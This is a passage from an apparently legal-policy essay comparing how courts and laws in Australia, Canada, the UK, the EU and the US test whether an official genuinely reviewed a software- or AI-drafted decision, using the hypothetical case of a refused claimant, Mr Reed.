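American law makes it difficult for Mr Reed to take the obvious next step and ask Ana whether she read the file. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock agents in Kansas City challenged the rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services. The trial court let them question him at length about how thoroughly he had studied a record of 1,340 printed pages and thousands more pages of exhibits. The US Supreme Court said he should never have faced those questions. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a judge about how she reached her judgment, and the Court thought administrators deserved the same respect.

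A related doctrine, the presumption of regularity, leads courts to assume that officials followed proper procedures and gave their genuine reasons, but not that the decision was reasonable or lawful. The presumption saves agencies from litigation over small procedural errors and lets decision-makers rely on their staff to manage large records (Kranz, *When Government Gets It Right*, 2025). A challenger can overcome it only with clear evidence, such as public statements that contradict the official explanation, documents released under freedom of information law, or the unusual speed of a decision. Courts have rarely found the evidence sufficient.

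Speed looks like the most promising of these for Mr Reed, since software logs might show that Ana approved his refusal in forty seconds. But if everyone in the office signs every letter that quickly, his refusal was not unusually fast.

The best-known case in which a court examined whether a stated reason was the real one is the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found that the evidence before him supported his decision and that he had explained it reasonably, so he would have won under *State Farm* alone.

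Ross lost because the challengers had obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material, along with testimony from officials. He had begun trying to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights were a factor. His policy director did not know why he wanted it, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Staff asked two other parts of the government to request the data before the Justice Department agreed to do so, in a letter that Ross's department had helped to write. The Court concluded that his only stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. Within a week, the government announced that the census form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

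The ruling shows that a court can reject reasons that are adequate on paper because they were not the real ones. But judges ordinarily need a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they let a challenger look beyond the official record, and even in this case the majority thought the trial court had ordered that step too early. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented from the rejection of the stated reasons, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He expected the record would almost never contain proof that a stated reason had played no part in a decision.

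It is hard to say whether Ana's unread letter would count as contrived. The medical reasoning in it played no part in her decision to sign, so the mismatch between her stated and actual reasons is as complete as the one the Court found in Ross's case. But Ross had gone looking for a justification, while Ana has no hidden motive and may sincerely believe that the software is right, and carelessness is not obviously bad faith. The office could also argue that the decision is the agency's rather than hers, and that its software did give weight to the gap in treatment.

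That defence would probably succeed unless Mr Reed could show something worse than inattention. If managers had set up the drafting software to find grounds for refusal whatever the file contained, they would look much more like Ross's policy director. Even then, the draft might protect them by giving several grounds, which an AI system can easily produce. The Court accepted that agencies often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and it stressed that Ross had given only one. In *Honesty in Reason*, Flesch (2022) advises agencies to state multiple reasons to help avoid a finding of pretext.

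Courts elsewhere are also reluctant to infer what an official was thinking. EU judges can annul an act for misuse of powers, but they look for objective evidence that the authority acted mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated. According to Estates Gazette, the English Court of Appeal held in the Dover case that the councillors' reasons could fail to show they had applied the right test without proving they had applied the wrong one. This is fair to officials who reason well but explain their reasoning badly. By the same logic, a letter that applies the right test perfectly should not prove that Ana applied it.

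### What Mr Reed would have to prove

He would need evidence from outside the letter, and the office holds nearly all of it.

| Evidence | What it might show | How the office could reply |
|---|---|---|
| A log in which Ana has the file open for forty seconds | She did not read it before signing | She read it earlier, or on paper |
| An AI draft identical to the final letter | She changed nothing | The draft was right |
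| A target of sixty letters a day | Nobody could have read all the files | Staff or software had prepared them properly |
| Ana's own sworn account | The letter does not give her reasons | The court has no good ground to demand one |

Any of these replies might be true. The log and the target would be much more persuasive together than either alone, because a target that leaves no time to read makes it less likely that Ana read the file at another time.

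Getting the evidence is harder. Ross's opponents included states with their own legal departments, and their chance came when he filed a supplementary memo that revealed a longer history than he had first described. An American claimant has to show bad faith before he can demand the documents most likely to prove it. Agencies also tend to treat drafts as internal deliberations, which they do not normally have to disclose. A British claimant can rely on the authority's duty of candour, but Ana's lawyers may not know what happened if her office keeps no logs. Other doctrines require an official to have considered a case personally, but a claimant who invokes them has much the same difficulty proving what happened.

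The sworn account could still do the most damage. The housing officer in *Ermakov* undermined his council's letter by explaining what he had really thought. If Ana truthfully said that she had followed the recommendation and first read the letter when Mr Reed sued, the office would struggle to defend the letter.

### Decisions that nobody challenges

The reported cases are a poor sample of official decisions because they include only those that somebody challenged in court and pursued to a judgment. AI drafting could make the sample more misleading, because people are more likely to sue over a vague or obviously careless letter than over one that seems to answer every point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office wrongly refuses 100 people a year in vague letters, and that ten of them sue and eight win. It then switches to AI-drafted letters and still wrongly refuses 100 people a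 year, but only three sue and one wins. Anyone who counted the judgments would think the office had improved.

Some mistakes rarely reach court. A claimant who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to complain, and there are no neighbours to object, as there are when someone plans to build 521 houses in a valley. Courts also do not see the cases where the duty to give reasons prevents a mistake. If Ana finds the clinic's letter while trying to write a refusal and grants the claim instead, no court will hear of it. We therefore cannot tell from case law how often having to write reasons changes an official's mind.

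Engstrom and Ho think court review after the event is badly suited to algorithmic decisions, and propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for humans to decide without the algorithm. Agencies could then compare the two sets of outcomes, including those for people who would never have sued.

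## Court rulings on whether the official or the system decided

Some legal doctrines let a judge examine the conduct of the official who signed a decision letter, as well as the letter itself. Mr Reed could argue that Ana never really considered his case, that she let the software decide for her, or that her office knew too little about the software to rely on it. Claimants have won on grounds like these, but often with evidence that Mr Reed would be unlikely to get.

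### Active consideration

Australian courts are unusually willing to ask whether an official thought about a case. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had protected a site at Hindmarsh Island from a planned bridge because Aboriginal women regarded it as sacred. A statute required him to consider people's written representations personally, but he had relied on a summary of some important ones. The Federal Court ruled against him. Justice Burchett said the minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but had to judge their worth himself. Justice Kiefel thought a minister who read only a summary would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations. The chief justice described consideration as "an active intellectual process", and later courts adopted his phrase.

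In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia held that a minister had not spent enough time considering two visa cancellations. On the afternoon of 14 December 2016, judges had ruled that he had unlawfully cancelled two men's visas, and ordered the men's immediate release from detention. A little over four hours later he cancelled both visas again, seven minutes apart. The papers came to more than 700 pages, and the court found that he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases, or about 16 pages a minute. He signed the statements of reasons that his department had drafted, without changing a word, and one of them said he had given "full consideration to all the information before me".

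The judges warned that they would not make such a finding lightly, and that claimants had to support it with clear evidence. These claimants had unusually good evidence. They were still in detention hours after the release order, so the chief justice had demanded an explanation, and officials gave some of their accounts of that evening in response. The minister gave no evidence. If he had waited until the following week to decide, perhaps nobody would have known how long he spent.

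Donnelly (2018) agrees that the minister had not properly considered the cases, but finds the judgment paradoxical because the court also made some effort to credit him with active thought when discussing his justifications. A court may find this hard to avoid when it reads a careful statement of reasons. The department's drafts did contain careful thinking, although the minister had not done it.

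The court in *Carrascalao* was less strict than Kiefel about summaries. It allowed ministers to rely on them if they were accurate and sufficiently full, but said a materially deficient summary could lead a court to infer that the minister had not decided properly. It also warned that an argument may lose its force when somebody else condenses it. The possibility of that inference could help Mr Reed if the software's summary left out the clinic's letter, because he could prove the omission by comparing two documents, without needing to know what Ana was thinking.

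A claimant whose only evidence is a suspicious pattern has a weaker case. Moses Folau, a New Zealander living in Australia, lost his visa after a conviction for violence. In *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia had to assume that, for about 15 months, the minister had signed reasons drafted by other people, without changing them, in every visa refusal and cancellation he personally decided. The minister's lawyers had neither admitted nor denied this, which counted as an admission under the court's rules. Folau argued that the drafts could not have matched the minister's own reasoning every time, because two people rarely weigh so many considerations in exactly the same way.

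Folau still lost because none of the three judges thought he had proved that the minister failed to consider his case, though two called the practice a cause for concern. A minister may adopt a draft that reflects his actual reasons, and nobody knew how long this minister had spent on Folau's papers. The pattern was also weaker evidence than it looks because it covered only refusals and cancellations, leaving out any cases in which the minister had read a file and let the person stay.

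In *Chetcuti*, a minister had allegedly taken no more than eleven minutes to decide. The Federal Court of Australia mentioned that the claimant could seek disclosure of how and when the minister decided, ask for subpoenas, or invite the court to draw conclusions from the minister's silence. If Ana's office logs when she opens and closes each file, an Australian claimant would have a realistic chance of learning about the forty seconds she spent on the file.

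### Delegation and fettering

An official generally cannot pass a legal power to someone the law has not authorised to use it. Ministers could not function if courts applied this rule strictly, so under an English case from 1943, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, civil servants can usually decide in a minister's name. This is justified partly because the minister answers to Parliament for what the civil servants do. Software fits this arrangement badly, since it holds no office and nobody can discipline it. But an agency that uses a decision-support system will say that it has delegated nothing, because an official clicks the button.

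Under the rule against fettering discretion, an official with a choice to make must not bind herself in advance to a policy, however sensible, and must be ready to depart from it when a case calls for that. Pasquale reports Yee-Fui Ng's view that British and Australian claimants might use this rule against officials who rely too much on technology, and that American law has no equivalent.

Written evidence from his office would help Mr Reed most. An instruction never to override the software would be strong evidence of fettering, and so might a rule that every override must go through three managers. If Ana and her colleagues follow the software out of habit, there is no such document. Mr Reed could show that they agree with it 99% of the time, but after *Folau* an Australian court might call that a cause for concern and still dismiss his case.

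### What the office knew about its software

British judges can also ask whether an authority informed itself properly. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and drop its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education minister doubted that the council could organise the selection in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

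Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty applies to officials who use AI. When a system materially influences a decision, he says, the official should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much she needs to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system.

Under this approach, Mr Reed would have much less need to prove what Ana was thinking. He could ask whether anyone had tested the software on claims like his, what its error rate was, and whether the office knew how it handles gaps in treatment. The answers should be in documents about the software, and the authority's duty of candour would help him get them. Ben Green wanted agencies to justify their algorithms before using them, and Huq reads English law as already requiring some of that justification.

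The duty could also apply to Ana's own conduct. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) observes that automation bias matters most where an official works alongside an automated process. A caseworker who stops looking once she sees the word "refuse" has arguably failed to inform herself, whatever reasons she gives in her letter.

The main obstacle is *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III. The court held that how far to inquire is primarily for the authority to decide. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook, questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because an authority that relies heavily on a recommendation may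 be acting irrationally if it knows nothing about the system's reliability.

Huq is probably right about an office that asked no questions. But a more typical office will have a supplier's report that gives an overall accuracy of, say, 94%. Even if the report doesn't mention claimants whose clinics closed, a judge could easily find that a reasonable authority would have been satisfied with it. A court is therefore more likely to find a breach of the duty when an office knows nothing about the system than when its knowledge is shallow, and an office can meet the duty without Ana reading any files.

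### A letter that nobody decided to send

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and posted a letter stating that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said it had not yet decided whether to waive most of the interest, and later waived almost none of it.

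In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that a letter from the tax office naturally meant that a lump sum would settle Pintarich's whole debt, including interest. But the officer responsible for the letter testified that he had not read it before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much interest, and his note from the time said that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Two of the judges held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Because the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, they held that he had not decided to waive it, and Pintarich lost.

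Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the requirement of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He also objected that an authority should not be able to disown a letter because it did not match what its officer was thinking. The majority thought such situations were unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted this. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, and the tax office considered the ruling consistent with earlier cases.

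In this case, the rule that decisions require thought protected the authority, though it may sound like protection against rubber-stamping. Only the authority knew what its officer had been thinking, and it called him as a witness because his evidence helped. If Mr Reed received an automated letter granting his claim, the office might later use *Pintarich* to argue that nobody had granted it. The ruling would help him less against a refusal, because the Hobart officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, while Ana did reach a conclusion of sorts when she chose to go along with the software.

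### The Chinook cases

Canadian visa officers use Chinook, which the immigration department describes as an Excel-based tool for displaying information from its case system. The department says Chinook contains no AI and does not recommend decisions. But it does provide ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to the applicant. Many rejected applicants have argued that the tool, not the officer, decided their cases.

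Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to open a lift installation business in Canada, made this argument before the Federal Court of Canada in *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that the use of AI made no difference to whether the decision was reasonable, because otherwise the court would "elevate process over substance". CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence* quotes another passage in which he called the use of AI "irrelevant".

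The court's best evidence of human thought was the officer's notes. According to the notes, the business plan forecast profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients, and budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse to hold the equipment. In 2022, it would have been hard to write those notes without reading the plan. A language model could now write similar notes in seconds, so they would be much weaker evidence of human thought.

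In *Mehrara* (2024), an Iranian family challenged the refusal of a study permit and a visa. They asked to see the officer's working notes and the Chinook spreadsheet. The judge refused because he could compare their evidence with the officer's reasons without them. He wrote that an official's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when a court assesses reasons, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He rejected as speculative the argument that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, and said that the family's estimate of how little time the officer had was based on untested assumptions.

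The officer in *Mehrara* admitted under cross-examination that she did not know what Chinook's "risk indicators" were. Her admission helped the government, because the judge concluded from it, and from the absence of any flagged indicator in the case notes, that the indicators had played no part in her decision. If a British court accepted Huq's argument, an official who knew so little about a tool might find it harder to defend relying on it.

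The refusals in *Haghshenas* and *Mehrara* also both contain the fragment "Weighing the factors in this application.", with a full stop where a comma should be, followed by the same sentence about the applicant not leaving Canada. Officials often reuse text, so this does not show that either officer failed to think. But a claimant who sees only his own letter would take the sentence for somebody's assessment of him.

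The family in *Mehrara* won anyway, because the officer had called the study plan illogical without answering their detailed explanation of it. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes the same pattern in other cases. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. In *Safarian* (2023), the notes were largely boilerplate, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not dealt properly with the applicant's study plan, but the judge did not find that Chinook had caused this.

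Canadian applicants can win by showing that an officer ignored their evidence, but proof that the officer used software barely helps them. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that the 2025 ruling *Pjetracaj* may go further and require clear evidence of how an official used AI. Applicants would struggle to provide that evidence if the department no longer had the material. The judge in *Mehrara* warned that systematically deleting what Chinook generates is not best practice.

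This approach makes sense for poorly reasoned refusals, and it spares courts from investigating every officer's state of mind. But it treats written analysis as proof that the officer considered the evidence, and analysis drafted by an AI does not prove that.

### When the score counts as the decision

Data protection law in Europe gives people special rights over solely automated decisions, so European courts can also rule that a human's part in a decision was too small to count, without finding that the person's reasons were bad.

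In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a lender with a score for a woman whose loan application then failed. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. On that view, the woman could not have obtained an explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and the agency would not have to. The German court had reported that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and nobody examined a loan officer's reasoning.

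This makes patterns of behaviour much more useful to a claimant than they were in *Folau*. Mr Reed could point out that Ana's office refuses nearly everyone the software recommends refusing. The office might answer that the case concerned two separate companies, whereas its own staff review the recommendations. It might also say that the software is good, and a low override rate alone cannot rule that out.

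In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a formula alone would not do. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. Mr Reed might learn from such an explanation that he would have passed without the seven-month gap, but he still would not know whether Ana had noticed the reason for it.

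Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts because its systems had detected signs of fraud. In the litigation that followed, it said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases first. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not in April 2023, because Uber had failed to show what its reviewers had done or what qualified them to do it. On the evidence it had, the appeal court regarded their involvement as little more than symbolic.

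The drivers could not have proved this, since they had never met the reviewers. They won because the court expected Uber to back up its account of the review. Folau had much stronger evidence of a pattern but lost, mainly because he had to prove what the minister had not done.

In 2019 the Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on the use of an algorithm that had assigned schoolteachers to posts across Italy, placing some far from home or at a teaching level they had not chosen. In April it held that the authorities could use algorithms, but that people must be able to learn the rule an algorithm applies and judges must be able to review it fully. In December it added that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision, and that a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.

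The teachers did not have to show that a particular official had been inattentive, because the system provided no way to explain where it had sent them. The principle is less useful against an office like Ana's, where a person can reject each recommendation. The Council of State required that a person have this power, but its test does not measure how often anyone uses it.

### Invented authorities

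Courts have also caught officials relying on text that nobody had checked. In March 2025 an Indian tax officer assessed the income of the company KMG Wires at about 279 million rupees, when it had declared 31 million. To justify part of the increase, he cited three court decisions that did not exist. The Bombay High Court quashed the assessment in October. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier's Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the order, in which the judges said that officials who exercise quasi-judicial functions must not rely on what AI gives them without verifying it.

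ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) described the non-existent decisions cited in the assessment order as AI-generated. The judges clearly suspected this, but they left it to the tax authority to explain where the citations came from. They could quash the order without knowing, because a decision that doesn't exist cannot support an assessment, whoever invented it.

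In the same year, staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, named people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. The judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told Senator Chuck Grassley in letters that an intern had used the AI in one case and a law clerk in the other, and that the drafts had been issued without the usual checks. Both had withdrawn the orders after lawyers pointed out the mistakes.

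A Canadian ruling of November 2026 shows why a fabricated citation is poor evidence of how a decision was made. A refugee tribunal had removed a man's protected status because of a harassment conviction in Hungary. The central question was whether this kind of harassment is a serious crime, and the tribunal quoted a Federal Court ruling that it is. The judge in *Horvath* could find no such ruling and sent the case back. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* that nobody raised the use of AI in the proceedings. The man's own lawyer thinks the adjudicator was careless with a large amount of case law, and the tribunal says it directs its members not to use AI for their decisions.

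Like an error planted to test a reviewer, an invented citation shows that whoever signed the document did not check that part of it, whether a machine or a tired adjudicator made the mistake. The other side's lawyers can easily find it because they can search for the case without access to the official's files.

Some of these decisions would probably have failed even if every citation had been real. The Indian tax officer had also written that a supplier never answered his enquiry, although it had sent a reply of about 100 pages. He had not shown the company how he calculated the other increase either. The judge in *Horvath* found several errors besides the phantom quotation, though he said that merely forgetting to cite a genuine ruling would have been inconsequential.

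The American orders are more troubling because, without the invented people and quotations, the losing side would have had an ordinary order to appeal against and no reason to ask who wrote it. The Indian tax authority first responded by issuing a correction to deal with the missing cases, while maintaining that the tax was right. An office that runs its drafts through a citation checker can make such corrections before anyone sees the letter, and the claimant would then lose the most visible sign that the official had not checked it.

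### Who has to prove what

The same neglected file could therefore produce different results in different countries.

| Legal system | What would help Mr Reed most | What would probably not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A record showing that Ana had no time to read the file | A long run of unaltered drafts |
| Canada | Important evidence that the letter does not answer | Proof that she used a tool |
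| United Kingdom | Proof that the office knew almost nothing about its software | Proof that further checks would have been sensible |
| EU | Figures showing that the recommendation nearly always settles the outcome, or an office that cannot describe its own review | A high rate of agreement with software that is usually right |
| United States | Strong evidence of bad faith | Suspicion that nobody read the file |

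Australian law addresses most directly whether the official thought about the case, but it usually leaves the claimant to prove that the official did not. The Amsterdam appeal court's approach, which puts the burden of proof on the office, is better for the claimant because the office has the logs and knows its reviewers. It also gives the office a reason to keep good records, whereas a Canadian department may be safer if it keeps few.

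An office that expects to have to prove human involvement will prepare for it, perhaps by requiring Ana to keep each file open for at least five minutes and tick a box to confirm that she has considered the evidence. The form the Australian minister signed already had such a statement printed on it. A court would then have to ask what Ana did during the five minutes, since she could have left the file open without reading it.

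## What statutes and regulations require of the human reviewer

Lawmakers can define in advance what counts as a real review, so that a court doesn't have to reconstruct what a reviewer did while the file was open. Most recent rules set requirements for the reviewer and her working conditions, such as the authority to change the result or enough training to understand the software. Hardly any require her to write down why she agreed with the software's result. Several also apply only when the human's part in the decision is small, which gives an office a reason to add a person to the process, or to appear to.

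### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not require the human who intervenes to give reasons. People also have a right to know how the system reached its result, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirmed, but that explanation does not cover the reviewer's reasoning.

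Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which is consistent with the Amsterdam ruling against Uber.

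The UK has replaced Article 22 with a looser rule. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally take such decisions if they provide the safeguards in the new Article 22C, which requires them to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The information could include reasons, but Article 22C doesn't explicitly require them.

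The rule is stricter for Mr Reed because his claim depends on medical records. A significant decision based even partly on health data may not be solely automated unless he explicitly consents or the office meets further conditions, including a substantial public interest. If neither applies, the office may refuse his claim only if Ana is involved enough that the decision isn't solely automated. Her involvement also determines which safeguards he gets.

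The only factor the Act requires everyone to consider when judging whether human involvement is meaningful is how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular kind of involvement is or isn't meaningful. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions don't count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if no one ever uses it.

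Official guidance gives some of the missing detail. The ICO's *Human review* says reviewers should have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, also says review should be timely and more than a token gesture. Ana could meet all these conditions and still sign Mr Reed's letter unread, because they describe what she is able to do.

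### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a similar limitation. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that assesses claims for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

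The Act's strictest requirement for human review covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The system's logs must record who they were, but the Act does not require either of them to record why they confirmed the match.

Article 86 comes closer to a duty to give reasons. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so Mr Reed would have this right even if Ana had read his file carefully. But he has to ask for the explanation, and the article doesn't say that the person who made the decision must write it, so an AI system could draft it weeks later.

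The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment also delayed these duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 relies on the same definition of high-risk, so it probably won't help many people before those dates either.

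### Colorado's presumption

Colorado took a different approach in SB 26-189, which was signed in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan, health care or public benefits (Byte Back, 2026). It may apply even if a human makes the final decision.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision, Rule 6.2. If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision, the rule presumes that the output materially influenced the result. The organisation can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than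 the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies to her because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

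This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, whereas in *Folau* it was on the claimant. Ana's office would have to show that she had enough time, which would be a problem because she spent forty seconds with the file.

Under Rule 6.3, it also counts as evidence if the organisation "made a decision that was not consistent with" the output. That makes sense for the case being decided, because someone who rejects a recommendation has not simply followed it. If the attorney general also accepted it as evidence about other cases, an employer might want a few overrides on file whether or not the software had been wrong.

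An August draft of the rules rewarded something close to a reasons-first procedure. A reviewer who recorded her judgment before seeing the output could have used the record to rebut the presumption, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. The adopted wording may reward the same practice, since it covers only outputs that someone reviews before or during the decision. If a manager chooses a candidate, writes down why and then opens the scores, the scores are arguably not covered, as long as she doesn't change her mind after seeing them.

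The same draft excluded tools that only summarise material or draft text for a human to review, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) notes. Such an exclusion means offices don't have to treat ordinary word processors as decision-making tools. But it would also exclude a tool whose summary left out the clinic's letter, and that omission could harm Mr Reed as much as a bad score.

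Once the law applies, a rejected person must receive a disclosure within 30 days explaining the tool's role. They can also ask for a human review, which the organisation must finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft required a review only where it was commercially reasonable, with a presumption in favour of one when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. The reviewer had to be independent where feasible and able to overturn the result.

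This second review is the most demanding in any of these laws, because the reviewer has to work without the software. The disclosure is weaker, because Mr Reed would learn what part the score played but not necessarily why Ana found it convincing. In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked the state to close this gap. She proposed reasons specific to each decision and records of what human reviewers had actually considered.

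Business groups think the presumption is too broad. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it should be narrowed to match the statute. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wants to exempt general-purpose tools where a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. They have a point about the burden, since a manager who barely glanced at a score must still be able to prove that she did her job. But Ana has full authority even when she signs a letter unread, so CCIA's exemption would exempt the cases that most need checking.

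Nobody knows yet how the presumption will work. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. As Staney reports, a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### California's corroboration rule

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work product or witness interviews. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) draws these details from law firms' summaries. An employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or judges to be misleading.

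Suppose Ana works in California for a private firm that processes claims, and its productivity software recommends dismissing her because she spends too long on each file. Her manager would have to find evidence besides the software's numbers to support the recommendation. If he reads her letters and sees that they are unusually thorough, he might decide not to dismiss her.

The law therefore requires evidence when the reviewer agrees with the machine, whereas the Abu Dhabi guidance tends to call for a reason when the reviewer disagrees. California's approach is better suited to catching rubber-stamping. But a manager who must "corroborate" the machine's output has to look for support, and a long personnel file usually contains some. The file may also include warnings that the same software generated last year.

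Ana would then receive a notice saying that her employer had relied primarily on an automated system and that a human had corroborated the output. She could ask for a description of the data about her. Workers cannot sue under the law, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation. An earlier bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems were in use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, saying it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on even the most innocuous tools.

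California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California's regulations apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a company hires in both states, the same recruiter's work could therefore be presumptively covered in Colorado and exempt in California.

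### Rules that governments set for themselves

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it would still apply to Ana's office if she were in charge. The department first completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, and a department that refuses someone a benefit must explain how and why, including the system's role and the main factors in the decision. The questionnaire includes questions about whether staff can override the system and whether the department logs overrides, but not about whether it logs why staff agreed.

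In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, staff training and an opportunity to appeal. The memorandum does not require reviewers to give written reasons, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the safeguards.

| Rule | Must the reviewer write reasons? | Agreement or disagreement? | Who receives an explanation? | What counts as evidence of review? | Who has to prove it? |
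|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No distinction | The person affected, on request, about how the system worked | Authority, competence and use of all the relevant data, according to guidelines | The organisation |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | No | No distinction | The person affected, if the decision was solely automated | Mostly undefined, though profiling matters | The organisation, under its general duty to show compliance |
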